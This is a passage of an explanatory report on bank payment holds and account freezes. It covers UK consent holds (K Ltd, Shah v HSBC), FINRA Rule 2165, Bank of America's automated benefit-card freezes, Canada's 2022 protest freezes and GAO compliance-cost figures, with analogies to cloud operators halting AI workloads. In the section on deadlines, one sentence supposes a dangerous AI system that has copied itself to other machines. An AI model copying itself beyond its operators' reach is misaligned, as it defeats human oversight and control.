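The Court of Appeal set a very low threshold for these holds in *K Ltd v National Westminster Bank Plc & Ors* (2006). In August 2005 a trading company told NatWest to pay £235,000 for a consignment of mobile phones. It was selling them to a Swiss buyer for £215,200 and expected to profit by reclaiming £35,000 in sales tax. NatWest refused to pay or to discuss the refusal, and the company asked a judge to order the payment. The tax authority, which was handling the bank's report, first refused consent and then granted it 24 days after the company's instruction, on September 15.

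The company's lawyer argued that nothing was suspicious except that the deal involved mobile phones and the buyer had paid from an offshore account. The court replied that a bank needs only to think there is "a possibility, which is more than fanciful," that the money is criminal, even if it lacks reasonable grounds for thinking so. A judge could not order the bank to pay during the hold, because that would mean ordering it to commit a crime.

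Lord Justice Longmore defended this result by pointing to the deadlines. An earlier law had required banks to get consent but set no time limits, and banks had ended up in court to find out what they could do with customers' money. Under the 2002 Act, most holds ended within seven working days, and investigators who wanted to keep the money frozen beyond the moratorium had to go to a judge. He called this "a precise and workable balance." A legislature that copied the low threshold without the deadlines would lose much of his justification for it.

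### Shah v. HSBC

Jayesh Shah, a businessman based in Zimbabwe, sued HSBC's private bank for more than $300 million over four delayed payments. In July 2006 he moved about $28 million from Crédit Agricole in Geneva to HSBC in London. He told HSBC that someone seemed to be trying to get into his Swiss account and that he would soon want to send the money back. When he asked HSBC to return it that September, the bank suspected that the money was criminal property and asked the Serious Organised Crime Agency, the NCA's predecessor, for consent to send it. HSBC told Shah only that it was "complying with its UK statutory obligations."

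The bank then reported three more payments. The dates come from the High Court's *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2012).

| Amount | Bank's report | Consent | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $28,807,432.88 | September 21, 2006 | October 2 | October 3 |
| $7,282.50 | September 28, 2006 | None; Shah canceled on September 29 | None |
| $8,904,910.65 | February 7, 2007 | February 14 | February 15 |
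| £457,956.66 | February 28, 2007 | March 2 | March 5 |

Consent for the first payment came on the last of the seven working days. But Shah blamed most of his losses on the smallest payment, which he owed to a former employee, Kabra. When the money didn't arrive, Kabra told the Zimbabwean police that Shah might be under investigation in Britain for money laundering. The police searched Shah's home and offices. Zimbabwe's central bank asked him what the British investigation was about, and he couldn't say.

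In April 2007 the central bank seized investments that it valued at about $307 million. Two months later the British agency confirmed that it had never criminally investigated Shah, and the central bank agreed to return the investments, but not all the interest. Shah sued HSBC for delaying the payments and refusing to explain why. Much of his claim was for interest he said he could have earned in Zimbabwe, at rates of 450 to 550 percent a year.

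In 2009 a judge ruled for HSBC without a trial. The bank's solicitor had stated that at least three employees, whom he did not name, had suspected each payment. The judge thought this was enough because Shah did not accuse the bank of bad faith. The Court of Appeal partly reversed the ruling in *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2010). It agreed that Shah could not win by showing that the suspicion was irrational or resulted from the bank's carelessness. But HSBC was relying on its suspicion to excuse what would otherwise be a breach of contract, so it had to prove that someone at the bank had really been suspicious.

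The bank relied on *K Ltd*, in which Longmore, the same judge, had written that questioning bank employees would be almost pointless. He answered that *K Ltd* concerned an emergency application during the hold, when testimony might have alerted a suspect. By the time of a trial, that danger has usually passed, and a court can protect a witness still at risk. Accepting the solicitor's word would have given "carte blanche to every bank" to ignore its customers' instructions.

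The trial began in November 2011. Michael Wigley, the officer who had reported Shah, testified over six days. His office received about 10,000 internal reports a year and passed on about 4,500. He gave seven reasons for his suspicion, including the size of the first transfer, the quick return of the money to Geneva and Shah's connection to Zimbabwe. Several looked weak under questioning. The account manager had checked Shah's explanation with Crédit Agricole, but nobody had told Wigley, who accepted that knowing this would have answered some of his concerns. He also agreed that he had worded his report very poorly.

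Mr Justice Supperstone found that Wigley had honestly suspected the money was criminal, and that was enough. HSBC could not argue that paying would have been illegal, because by then both sides agreed that the money was clean. The judge instead found that an unwritten term in the contract let the bank wait for consent whenever it suspected money laundering. Counsel knew of no earlier case recognizing such a term. HSBC also relied on written clauses limiting its liability, but the judge would not enforce them because the bank offered no evidence that they were reasonable.

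Shah would have lost even without the unwritten term. The judge found that Zimbabwe's central bank had acted mainly because of its own concerns about him, and that HSBC could not have foreseen the seizure. Shah could also have paid Kabra from other funds. HSBC had no duty to give Shah the information it refused him, and was obliged to withhold it until July 2007.

The *Shah* trial is useful evidence on the Second Circuit's objection that banks can't prove good faith while their reports stay secret. The judge read the report and heard from the man who sent it, after the danger to any investigation had passed. British courts can therefore test whether a suspicion was honest. But HSBC spent more than four years defending a decision that its officer had made in a day, and the prospect of such a long case might deter some banks from acting.

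The 2023 exemption for partly suspect accounts might have prevented much of the dispute. Wigley had no suspicion about Shah's other deposits, but he believed that the $7,282.50 was coming from the account that held the $28 million and that his suspicion tainted everything in it. Under the current rule, HSBC could have kept the $28 million in the account and paid Kabra from any other money there.

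### The protection Parliament added later

In 2015 Parliament added a shield to section 338 of the 2002 Act. A bank that makes its report in good faith has no civil liability "in respect of the disclosure." Most US courts, by contrast, have refused to read a good-faith condition into the American shield.

The wording also leaves a familiar gap, because it mentions the disclosure but not the delay. A judge might decide that the shield covers the delay too, since the law gives a bank little choice but to wait once it has reported a suspicion. If not, the bank can still rely on the unwritten term from *Shah*. Neither the shield nor the term clearly protects a bank that freezes an account for its own reasons. When HSBC froze the account of a company called Kopp without notice, the High Court refused to decide without a trial whether a clause limiting the bank's liability was reasonable, according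 to Lewis Silkin's *High Court refuses summary judgment where bank account frozen without notice* (2024).

### American holds for older customers and digital assets

The United States has no general equivalent of the consent rule, but brokerages can hold payments when they think someone is exploiting an older or vulnerable customer. A typical case is a 78-year-old who suddenly asks her broker to send her savings to a man she met online. Rule 2165 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulator, allows these holds for customers aged 65 or over and for adults who cannot protect their own interests because of an impairment. The brokerage must reasonably believe that someone has exploited the customer, or has tried or will try to. This is stricter than the British test, which requires no reasonable grounds.

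The first hold lasts up to 15 business days, and the firm can add 10 more if its internal review supports its belief. Amendments that took effect in March 2022 let the firm add another 30 if it has reported the matter to a state regulator, a state agency or a court (FINRA, 2022). A customer can therefore be without the money for up to 55 business days, or about 11 weeks. According to JD Supra, the longer period gives state authorities time to investigate thoroughly. The amendments also extended the rule from withdrawals to securities trades.

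A British bank usually can't explain its hold, but a US brokerage must explain its own within two business days to everyone authorized to trade on the account and to the customer's chosen trusted contact. It can leave out anyone it suspects of the exploitation, according to CertFuel's *Temporary Holds for Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults*. The customer can then show that the payment is genuine. Firms can be open here because the customer is the suspected victim, and a warning may persuade her not to pay.

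FINRA Rule 2165 permits firms to place holds but does not require them to. Its safe harbor protects a firm only from three other FINRA rules, which cover fair dealing, misuse of customers' property and account transfers. It does not block a lawsuit by the customer, though some state laws do if the firm delayed the payment in good faith and with reasonable care.

The federal Senior Safe Act of 2018 covers more kinds of firm, including banks, but protects only reports. A firm that tells the authorities about suspected exploitation of someone aged 65 or over is immune from civil and administrative liability for the disclosure, provided that the person reporting acted in good faith and with reasonable care and the firm had trained its staff to spot exploitation. The Act does not authorize holds. A brokerage that uses both laws therefore has federal protection if its customer sues over the report,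 but must rely on state law or its contract if the customer sues over the hold.

In July 2025, the President's Working Group on Digital Asset Markets, a group of senior federal officials, recommended that Congress consider a "hold law" to protect institutions that temporarily hold digital assets while they investigate a suspicion. This would fill part of the gap for cryptocurrency. The GENIUS Act, passed that month, doesn't shield a stablecoin issuer that freezes tokens on its own suspicion. Drafts of the Senate's bill on digital-asset markets have included provisions on temporary holds, but Congress does not appear to have enacted any.

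A hold matters more for digital assets than for most bank payments, because a thief can move tokens through several addresses within minutes and nobody can reverse the transfers. A mistaken hold can also cost the customer more. If the price of bitcoin falls by 20 percent during a two-week hold, releasing the customer's bitcoin on time does not make up the loss.

### What a deadline changes

Suppose a mistaken hold costs the café in Leeds £1,000 a day. At the average of 2.8 days, the owner loses £2,800. If the NCA never replies, she waits ten days and loses £10,000. A refusal followed by every possible extension would hold her money for 225 days and cost her £225,000. Without a deadline, her losses would continue until she persuaded someone to act. Default release puts that burden on the investigators, who have to refuse in time and later convince a judge.

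A deadline works less well when most of the damage comes early. Kabra went to the police within days of not receiving his payment, and Shah's problems in Zimbabwe continued long after HSBC had released the $28 million.

A deadline also doesn't necessarily make a bank more selective about holds. After *Shah*, the customer bears the cost of a bank's honest mistake, so a shorter hold saves the customer money without changing what the bank pays. Shorter holds may even lead banks to impose more of them, because a customer who waits three days is less likely to sue or change banks than one who waits three months. The British figures can't show whether this happens, because the rule's basic deadlines haven't changed since it began.

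Default release is dangerous because silence can mean that investigators found nothing or that they never looked. In an invented example, banks hold 1,000 payments, and 40 of them are criminal. If investigators examine every report and catch 90 percent of the criminal payments, they stop 36, and 4 of the 964 released payments are criminal, or 0.4 percent. If they have time for only half the reports, they stop 18, and 22 of the 982 released payments are criminal, or 2.2 percent. A bank that hears nothing can't tell which rate applies.

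With ordinary payments, that risk may be acceptable. In one example published by the NCA, refusing a request led to a restraint order on more than £30,000 held by someone who had opened accounts under several identities, according to Financial Institutions News' *NCA publishes new SARs Reporter Booklet* (2024). If each criminal payment does £30,000 of harm, releasing a payment in the overloaded system causes about £670 of harm on average. Another day's delay would cost the café owner more than that. Investigators may also be able to trace and recover some of the money later.

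The answer changes when the possible harm is very large and irreversible. If each criminal payment did £1 billion of damage, even the careful system would cause about £4 million of harm per release on average, and holding every payment longer would usually be cheaper. A dangerous AI workload might be closer to this case, since refusing consent a day later can't recall a system that has copied itself to other machines.

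British law already has a partial answer in section 336C of the 2002 Act. If investigators have applied for an extension and the moratorium would otherwise end before the court decides, the hold continues automatically. Court delay therefore can't cause a release, but the hold still expires if investigators never apply.

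## Two mass freezes: US benefit accounts in 2020–21 and Canadian protest accounts in 2022

A timed hold usually stops one payment while someone decides what to do about it. In September 2020, Bank of America, acting on its own suspicion, began freezing unemployed people's accounts in bulk, with no deadline and without anyone examining them first. It later paid $225 million in penalties. In February 2022, Canadian financial firms froze about 257 accounts under a government order that protected the firms from lawsuits. Those freezes ended within nine days, but courts have since ruled that the government had no power to declare the emergency behind them.

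### How a fraud filter froze benefit accounts

Twelve states, including California, paid unemployment benefits through Bank of America prepaid debit cards. Each state decided who qualified and sent the money, and the bank loaded it onto the cards and dealt with the cardholders. In April 2020 the US unemployment rate reached 14.7 percent, and millions of people were claiming benefits for the first time. The cards attracted a lot of fraud that year, according to The Paypers' *Federal regulators fine Bank of America USD 225 mln*.

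A cardholder who finds a withdrawal she didn't make can report it to the bank and claim the money back. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the bank must investigate and reply within 10 business days. It can take up to 45 calendar days, or 90 in some cases, if it credits the disputed amount to her account in the meantime. Bank of America had also promised cardholders that they would not have to pay for unauthorized transactions they reported within a reasonable time.

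The bank therefore lost money on genuine claims and on false ones it failed to spot, such as a claim from someone who had made the withdrawal himself. Until late September 2020, its staff could compare the location of the transaction with the cardholder's home, check footage from the bank's cash machines or contact the cardholder.

Claims surged that summer, and on September 28 the bank began running them through an automated filter with three indicators of fraud. If a claim met any of the three, the bank rejected it and froze the account without investigating further, according to *Consent Order* (2022), the bank's settlement with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The freeze covered all the money in the account, and the bank refused new benefit payments into it.

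A trigger based on customers' complaints mostly puts at risk the people who ask for help. Suppose a thief took $300 from a card holding $2,000. If the cardholder reported the theft and her claim matched one of the filter's indicators, she lost the $300, access to the other $1,700 and her next benefit payment. The filter would not have frozen her account if she had not reported the theft.

The bank knew, or should have known, that some of the accounts it froze would not be fraudulent. In an internal presentation that September, it acknowledged that identifying fraud "would require a detailed review of specific accounts," and that the number of claims made such a review "unmanageable." CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement* describes the filter as a simple set of flags with a low threshold for freezing an account.

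The system also malfunctioned from October 4 to December 2 and did not freeze the accounts it flagged. When the bank discovered this, it froze most of them on or around December 17. Some people lost access to their benefits the week before Christmas over claims they had submitted as much as ten weeks earlier. The bank also applied the filter to more than 11,000 older claims from California that it had already investigated and paid, and took the money back.

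The CFPB found that the bank had rejected claims from more than 100,000 cardholders based on the filter's results alone. It counted about 188,000 rejected claims from people it considered wrongly refused. These figures don't give the filter's error rate, because the findings don't include the number of fraudsters it caught. They also omit the amount of money it saved.

### How people got their money back

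Cardholders went without their benefits for weeks or, in some cases, months. Some ran up late fees or missed phone and utility bills, and others faced eviction, foreclosure or car repossession.

Californians often had trouble finding out what had happened. When the bank wrote to reject their claims, it didn't mention that it had also frozen their accounts. In December 2020 it began sending a second letter several days after the freeze, but some people never received one. Callers spent hours on the phone, and some of the bank's agents wrongly told them that the state had ordered the freeze.

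To regain access, Californians generally had to prove their identity to the state's Employment Development Department instead of the bank. In July 2020 the department had about 1,400 staff to handle an average of 6.7 million calls a week, and in August it answered and resolved 1 percent of its calls. The bank had been in touch with the department at least weekly that summer but hadn't told it about the filter. The bank made an exception for people whose complaints of hardship reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media.

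On March 18, 2021, the bank replaced the freeze with a lighter restriction. The card still stopped working, but the cardholder could restore it by proving her identity directly to the bank. Until June 8, the bank kept rejecting claims solely because of the filter's results.

An invented example shows how much a faster release can help. Suppose 1,000 people file claims, 400 of them false. The filter flags 360 of the false claims and 120 of the 600 genuine ones, so a quarter of the accounts it freezes belong to honest people. If each waits three weeks, together they lose 2,520 days of access. Flagging half as many honest people would reduce the total to 1,260 days, while keeping the same filter and releasing honest people within a day would reduce it to 120.

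However, the quick check has to test the specific suspicion. Proof of identity can catch someone who obtained benefits in another person's name, but it can't show whether a real cardholder is lying about a withdrawal.

### What the bank paid, and why no shield applied

On July 14, 2022, the CFPB fined Bank of America $100 million, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency fined it another $125 million (OCC, 2022). Both agencies also ordered the bank to compensate cardholders. The bank accepted the CFPB's order without admitting or denying the findings, so no court ruled on them.

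The CFPB concluded that rejecting claims without a reasonable investigation had violated the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. For the freezes in California, it relied on the general ban on unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Losing unemployment money is a substantial injury, and cardholders couldn't avoid it when they had to go through an overwhelmed state office to get a freeze lifted.

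The CFPB's finding on benefits is less well supported. The agency stated it in one sentence and did not estimate how much fraud the filter had prevented. Even so, the bank's change in March 2021 suggests that it could have prevented much of that fraud while unfreezing honest customers' accounts sooner. The OCC relied on a similar ban in the Federal Trade Commission Act and also found weaknesses in the bank's risk management.

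Neither of the main US shields would have protected Bank of America, because the case wasn't about reports to the government or compliance with sanctions. PYMNTS's *CFPB Fines Bank of America $100M Over Alleged Unlawful Account Freezing* reports that a bank spokesperson pointed to the role of the states that had hired the bank. However, the bank had adopted the filter on its own.

Under the CFPB order, the bank did not have to compensate people whose accounts it froze at a state benefits agency's request, under legal process, or over suspected fraud that it had investigated with law enforcement. This exception limited only what the bank owed under the settlement and did not give it immunity from lawsuits.

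For everyone else who qualified, the bank had to refund the disputed transactions and pay a lump sum for the harm caused by the freeze. People who could document larger losses could ask an independent administrator for more. This gave customers more than their own money back, but it came too late to prevent an eviction in the winter of 2020.

The penalties were about $1,200 for each of the 188,000 rejected claims, excluding compensation. This overstates the penalty for a mistaken freeze, because the penalties also covered other failings. Even so, a bank that expected to pay $1,200 immediately for each mistake would have had good reason to pay staff to review the claims. But the penalties came more than 21 months after the filter started, while rejecting a claim saved the bank money right away.

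Freezing an account saved the bank money even when the claim was genuine. A cloud operator usually loses revenue when it halts a workload, so it has less reason than the bank to be careless. But an operator short of chips might also profit from a mistaken halt if it could resell the capacity at a higher price.

The order now bars the bank from freezing a benefit card or rejecting a claim solely because of an automated filter. The bank can still use a filter to decide which claims its staff examine first.

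### Canada's order to freeze protesters' accounts

In late January 2022, protesters drove hundreds of trucks and other vehicles to Ottawa to oppose COVID-19 rules, including a vaccination requirement for drivers crossing the border. They blocked the city center for about three weeks. Other protesters blocked border crossings, including the Ambassador Bridge to Detroit, one of the most important trade routes between Canada and the United States. On February 14 the Canadian government declared a public order emergency, using the 1988 Emergencies Act for the first time.

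The government issued two sets of rules the next day, both published in Canada Gazette (2022). The Emergency Measures Regulations banned people from taking part in assemblies likely to lead to a breach of the peace, for example by seriously disrupting traffic or trade. They also restricted travel to these assemblies and banned giving money or other property to support them.

The Emergency Economic Measures Order then required financial firms to stop serving any "designated person," defined as anyone engaged "directly or indirectly" in the banned activities. Despite the term, the order didn't list any names or require anyone to do so. Because the trigger was conduct, each bank had to work out for itself whom the order covered.

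Firms had to check continually whether they held such a person's property. If they did, they could not deal with it, process related transactions or provide the person with financial services. They also had to report the property and any transactions involving it "without delay" to the federal police (the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, or RCMP) or the Canadian Security Intelligence Service. The order covered banks, credit unions, insurers, brokers, payment firms and crowdfunding sites. Insurers could keep most existing policies in force, but not those on vehicles used in the protests.

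The order took effect the day the government registered it, so firms had no time to prepare. Insurers had no guidance from their federal regulator when a law firm published *Emergency Order Impact on Insurers* on Mondaq. The order didn't define the "reason to believe" that triggered the duty to report. Civil liberties groups later argued that this left firms to act on hunches.

A bank might see that a customer had bought fuel in Ottawa, but not whether she had blocked a road, watched from the sidewalk or lived nearby. The definition also covered people who had done little, so the order, read literally, required banks to cut off someone who had only handed out food. The appeals court later noted that the ban on giving property to the assemblies applied to anyone who brought food or water to peaceful protesters while others disrupted traffic.

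### How police narrowed the freeze

The order let government bodies share information with banks, so banks did not have to rely on their own guesses for most of what followed. Between February 15 and 23, the RCMP gave financial institutions information about 57 people and entities, drawn from its own investigations and those of the Ottawa and Ontario police. As a result, firms froze about 257 accounts, an average of four or five per name, according to the Federal Court of Appeal's *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026). That total would exclude any account that a firm identified and froze without help from the police.

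Thousands of people had joined the protest in Ottawa alone, so the police named only a small share of those the order could have covered. Kristen Nagle, a nurse who later challenged the order in court, stayed near the protest and claimed that she had supported other participants. The RCMP did not give her name to financial firms, and no firm froze her accounts. In most cases, firms could look for the people the police had named instead of judging whether a customer's conduct met the order's vague terms.

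The freezes still reached people nobody suspected, because the order made no exception for joint accounts. The government argued that protesters could easily have evaded a freeze if the other account holder had kept access. That was probably true, but a person who shared an account with a protester could lose access to her own wages.

The order had no procedure for releasing accounts or contesting a freeze, and it did not require firms to notify customers. According to the government, a person stopped being covered as soon as she stopped taking part in the banned activities. But a bank could not see whether a customer had joined the protest or gone home. By February 22 the RCMP was telling firms that it no longer believed the people it had named were taking part. The government revoked the emergency on February 23, which also ended the order, so no account could have been frozen under it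 for more than nine days.

It is hard to tell how much the freezes helped end the protest. People began leaving Ottawa after the order, but between February 17 and 21 police also arrested 196 people and removed 115 vehicles. Police had already reopened the Ambassador Bridge on February 13, before the emergency began.

### What the immunity clause covered

Section 7 of the order stated that "no civil proceedings lie against an entity for complying with this Order." This shield was broader than the US one for SARs because it covered freezing accounts as well as reporting them. It also had no good-faith condition.

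The words "for complying" may not have protected a bank that froze the wrong person's account. The order required firms to stop serving designated persons, so a customer who shared a protester's name could argue that the bank wasn't complying with the order when it froze her account. The bank would reply that the order also required it to find out who was covered, and that an honest mistake in doing so still counted as complying. The US sanctions shield handles such mistakes better, because in *Nia* its wording protected even precautions that the rules didn't require.

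The clause protected an "entity," which the order defined to include corporations, partnerships and other organizations. Mondaq noted that the immunity did not appear to extend beyond entities. An employee who made the decision might therefore have needed another defense, whereas the SAR shield expressly covers employees.

The companion Regulations let people who suffered losses because of those Regulations apply to the government for compensation under the Emergencies Act. Giving banks immunity and having the government compensate innocent customers would protect those customers from losses without discouraging banks from acting. But the freeze order didn't repeat the compensation provision, so a customer would have had to base her claim on the Act itself.

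### What the courts decided

In January 2024 Justice Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that the government had not met the legal conditions for declaring an emergency. He also held that the order had violated the protection against unreasonable searches and seizures in the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. JURIST's *Federal court judge rules government lacked authority to invoke Emergencies Act* (2024) reported that his ruling covered both the freezes and the sharing of information with the authorities. In his view, most people who couldn't use the money in their accounts would think the government had seized it.

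The government appealed, arguing that its measures were targeted, proportional and time-limited, according to CityNews' *Feds appealing use of Emergencies Act during 'Freedom Convoy' at Supreme Court* (2026). It argued that the freeze was not a seizure because it was meant to discourage people from joining the blockades, not to investigate them. It accepted that handing over customers' financial information was a search, but called it reasonable in an emergency. It also said the order had to apply nationwide because protesters and their money came from across the country.

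The Federal Court of Appeal rejected the appeals in January 2026, agreeing that the government had lacked reasonable grounds for declaring a national emergency. It also found that the ban on assemblies was too broad and violated freedom of expression. The government could have limited the ban to the provinces where the protests were most active, or to people who were blocking roads. Nova Scotia and Ontario had already adopted such rules.

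This criticism matters for the freeze because the order's definition came from that ban. If the ban had covered only people blocking roads, the order would have covered far fewer customers, though banks would still have needed police help to identify them.

The court sided with the government on the freeze itself, because the Charter's protection against searches and seizures concerns privacy, and stopping someone from using her account reveals nothing about her. It found a violation only in the sharing of information. The challengers had objected that no judge or other neutral person had to approve the disclosures beforehand, and that nothing limited what police could do with the information.

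The Canadian outcome is almost the reverse of the US position, where reports have much stronger protection than freezes on suspicion. They differ partly because the Canadian judges were deciding what the government could require, while the US shields concern what customers can sue a bank for.

The case was against the government, and the challengers' arguments about searches and seizures did not concern the immunity clause. But the clause was part of an order that the Federal Court found the government had no power to make. A customer could argue that the immunity was invalid along with the rest of the order. A bank would answer that it had to obey the order while it was in force and couldn't wait for the courts to rule. Judges may well sympathize with the bank, but none appears to have decided the question.

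The US sanctions shield avoids much of this problem because Congress put it in the statute, separately from the orders that banks obey. A legislature that wants cloud operators to comply with an emergency order at once could also put their protection in a statute, and state that it continues even if a court later strikes down the order.

On October 22, 2026, the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the government's appeal and the cross-appeals of two civil liberties groups (*Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association*, 2026). The schedule for written arguments runs until May 2027. A public inquiry under Justice Paul Rouleau gave the government's position some support when it concluded in February 2023 that the situation had met the threshold for an emergency.

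### Why the protected banks froze fewer accounts

Both freezes took effect quickly, but the US one was far larger. If every Canadian account stayed frozen for the full nine days, customers lost a total of about 2,300 days of access. If Bank of America wrongly shut out just 50,000 people for two weeks each, they lost 700,000 days, about 300 times as much.

The Canadian firms had immunity and Bank of America did not, the opposite of what one would expect if shields were the main cause of excessive freezing. But the comparison is a poor test of shields, because other differences between the cases mattered more. Police gave the Canadian firms a short list, and the order as published set no penalty for missing someone who wasn't on it. Bank of America had to pay genuine claims and any false ones it failed to catch, so it had a financial reason to reject claims whether or not it expected lawsuits.

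The process for releasing accounts also differed. The RCMP had supplied the names and could withdraw them, and firms could then unfreeze the accounts. Bank of America sent customers to an agency that had played no part in the freezes and could barely answer its phones.

The order gave Canadian customers no way to get their accounts unfrozen other than waiting for the emergency to end, so they were fortunate that it was short. If the protests had lasted for months, a person the police had named by mistake would have had to wait for them to notice the error, or sue the government while her accounts stayed frozen. The appeals court ruled almost four years after the order ended.

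## What compliance costs banks and their customers

Bank of America let a filter reject claims because it thought its staff could not review them one by one. Reviewing alerts is also one of the largest costs of complying with the BSA. The best official figures come from the study for which GAO surveyed investigators. GAO also measured what 11 banks and credit unions spent on BSA compliance in 2018.

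### What GAO counted

GAO chose 11 institutions of different types, sizes and locations, and considered how many SARs each filed. Two had more than $50 billion in assets, and the two smallest had less than $50 million. GAO warned that the results don't represent banks in general. None of the 11 had faced a recent formal enforcement action over money laundering rules, so the figures leave out the cost of rebuilding a failed program. GAO also didn't assess the quality of the programs, so a cheap one may be efficient or may miss a lot.

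GAO's study covered the direct costs of staff time, software and outside firms, but not fines, office space or sanctions checks. It put one large bank's costs at about $15 million. The bank's compliance department had a budget of about $13 million, but GAO also counted the time that tellers and branch managers spent on compliance.

Total compliance costs ranged from about $14,000 to about $21 million. They averaged about 2 percent of operating expenses at the three smallest institutions and 0.6 percent at the three largest. Across all 11 institutions, they ranged from 0.4 to 2.4 percent, according to ABA Banking Journal's *GAO Estimates Bank Costs for AML/BSA Compliance* (2020).

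On average, banks spent 29 percent of their compliance money on checking who customers were and what they used their accounts for. Reporting took 28 percent, nearly all of it for SARs. Another 18 percent paid for written policies, training and audits, and 17 percent for software and general consultants. Most of the rest went to keeping records of wire transfers and searching for names that investigators had sent.

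The cost of each task varied widely, as five of GAO's institutions show.

| Institution | Assets | Cost of checks per new account | SARs filed | Cost per SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large bank | $51–100 billion | $6 | 6,757 | $499 |
| Community bank | $501–600 million | $17 | 9 | $4,088 |
| Community bank | $401–500 million | $5 | 51 | $309 |
| Community bank | $101–200 million | $18 | 2 | $17,773 |
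| Credit union | $50 million or less | $8 | 1 | $887 |

The bank that paid $17,773 per SAR filed two reports about possible fraud against older customers, and each took about 80 hours. The bank that paid $309 per SAR mostly reported people who had split up cash deposits to avoid the $10,000 reporting rule, and each of those reports took less than two hours.

### What an alert costs

The community bank that filed nine SARs had reviewed about 7,000 alerts and investigated 60 of them. At $4,088 per SAR, it spent roughly $37,000 on the whole process, or just over $5 per alert, not counting software.

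Monitoring and investigation made up about 83 percent of what the banks GAO studied spent on suspicious activity reports (SARs), while completing and filing the reports made up only about 7 percent. This split helps explain why estimates of the time per SAR differ so much. FinCEN's estimate of 1.98 hours is slightly low even for the final stage, since nine of the 11 institutions needed at least two hours to research, complete and file a report. The banks' own estimate of more than 21 hours makes more sense if it includes work on alerts that never led to a report.

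It also means that a bank saves little by not filing once it has finished investigating. The largest bank in the study spent $1,325 per SAR. If 7 percent of that went on the filing itself, the bank would have saved about $93 per report by not filing, too little to justify risking a penalty.

Raising the dollar thresholds for reports would reduce banks' costs by a smaller percentage than it would reduce the number of reports. GAO cites a FinCEN analysis showing that doubling both thresholds in 2018 would have cut cash reports by 65 percent and SARs by 21 percent. But cash reports accounted for only about 3 percent of the banks' compliance costs, and filing SARs for less than 2 percent. If banks had kept monitoring as before, the change would have saved them only around 2 percent of their total compliance costs. They would save more if the higher thresholds also let them ignore alerts about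 smaller payments.

### Why small banks pay proportionally more

Some compliance costs hardly depend on how many customers a bank has, because every bank needs written policies, staff training and an independent audit. Nine of the 11 institutions paid outside auditors an average of about $14,000 a year. The two largest used their own staff, at a cost of about $400,000 and $600,000. They spent roughly 30 to 40 times as much, but each had more than 80 times the assets of eight of the nine smaller institutions.

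Automation also gives larger banks an advantage. In 2018 banks had to search their records for names on 28 lists from FinCEN. One small credit union searched by hand, which took about eight hours per list and used nearly a third of its compliance budget. The others used software, and most needed an hour or less per list. Two community banks checked a few thousand wire transfers manually, while two of the largest banks handled over a million each with very little staff time.

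Other costs grow with the number of customers. The largest bank spent $44 on checks for each new account, the most of any institution in the study. It opened many business accounts, which took more than an hour each to check, compared with about 30 minutes for a personal account. The cost of a one-time change can also grow with the number of customers. When FinCEN began requiring banks to identify the people who own their business customers, this bank spent about $3.7 million to prepare, or about $100 for each of the more than 36,000 business accounts it opened in 2018. A small credit union that opened one business account spent just under $100.

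Fixed costs and per-alert costs have different effects in a market with a few very large firms and many small ones, such as cloud computing. In an invented example, every firm pays $100,000 a year for systems, staff and an audit, plus $5 per alert. A large firm gets a million alerts and a small one gets 1,000.

| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $5.1 million | $105,000 |
| Cost per alert | $5.10 | $105 |
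| Increase if fixed costs double | 2% | 95% |
| Increase if alerts double | 98% | 5% |

A rule that adds fixed costs gives large firms an advantage, and may lead small ones to merge, leave the market or buy compliance services from a vendor. The government can exempt small firms or lighten their duties. The OCC lightened some duties for community banks in November 2025, when it simplified their examinations and dropped an annual data request, according to Davis Polk. If small firms are fully exempt, however, customers who want to avoid checks will look for one.

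A rule that produces many alerts costs large firms more in total, but doesn't put small ones at the same disadvantage. It gives every firm a reason to make its monitoring less sensitive and to avoid customers who set off alerts. How much a firm spends depends heavily on the cost of each review. If each of the community bank's 7,000 alerts had needed a day of an engineer's time, at a hypothetical $800 a day, the bank would have spent $5.6 million to find nine cases worth reporting. A cloud operator that needs engineers to judge a workload could afford far fewer false alarms.

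### Newer surveys and larger totals

GAO's figures are eight years old. Since then, wages have risen and banks have automated more of the work, so current costs could be higher or lower.

*Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), from the US agency FinCEN, proposed a voluntary survey of compliance costs at casinos, insurers, money services businesses (such as check cashers and companies that send money for customers) and other firms that aren't banks. FinCEN estimated that 279,715 firms would respond, about 229,000 of them agents of money services businesses, and that each would need eight hours, an estimate it called high. In April 2026 the Treasury cut the plan back to a pilot among money services businesses, which will receive the survey through their trade associations, according to Orrick's *Treasury requests comment on proposed voluntary survey of BSA/AML compliance costs*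 (2026).

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) proposed a parallel survey for banks. It would ask what share of their compliance costs comes from SARs and from sanctions, and how much they spend on fighting financial crime beyond what the BSA requires (Reg Report, *FDIC seeking comments on proposed AML/CFT burden survey*, 2025). The FDIC plans to share the answers only in aggregate (Orrick, *FDIC requests comments on proposed survey of BSA/AML compliance costs*, 2026). Kim and Abele, writing for two banking associations, suggested that the survey cover several years for accuracy. A bank that replaced its monitoring software in 2024, for example, would report unusually high costs in a survey of that year alone.

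Neither agency appears to have published results. The survey answers may overstate typical costs, because firms with large compliance bills have more reason to respond to a voluntary survey that the government may use to loosen the rules.

Some published totals are much larger. Mayer Brown (2025) cites a LexisNexis figure of $61 billion a year for the United States and Canada. LexisNexis sells compliance products, so it benefits if firms think compliance is a huge expense. The figure is also hard to reconcile with GAO's study. If firms spent 0.6 percent of their operating expenses on compliance, as the largest banks in that study did, they would need about $10 trillion in operating expenses to reach $61 billion. Even at 2 percent, they would need about $3 trillion.

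The total could still be right, because it covers "financial crime compliance," which is broader than the BSA costs GAO counted, and GAO's sample is too small to project onto two countries. But it doesn't measure what firms would save if the rules changed, because banks would check customers' identities to prevent fraud even without the BSA. FinCEN wants firms in its survey to separate out the costs that the law adds. For anyone designing a new duty, the cost per alert and per customer is more useful than an industry total.

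### Customers who cost more than they earn

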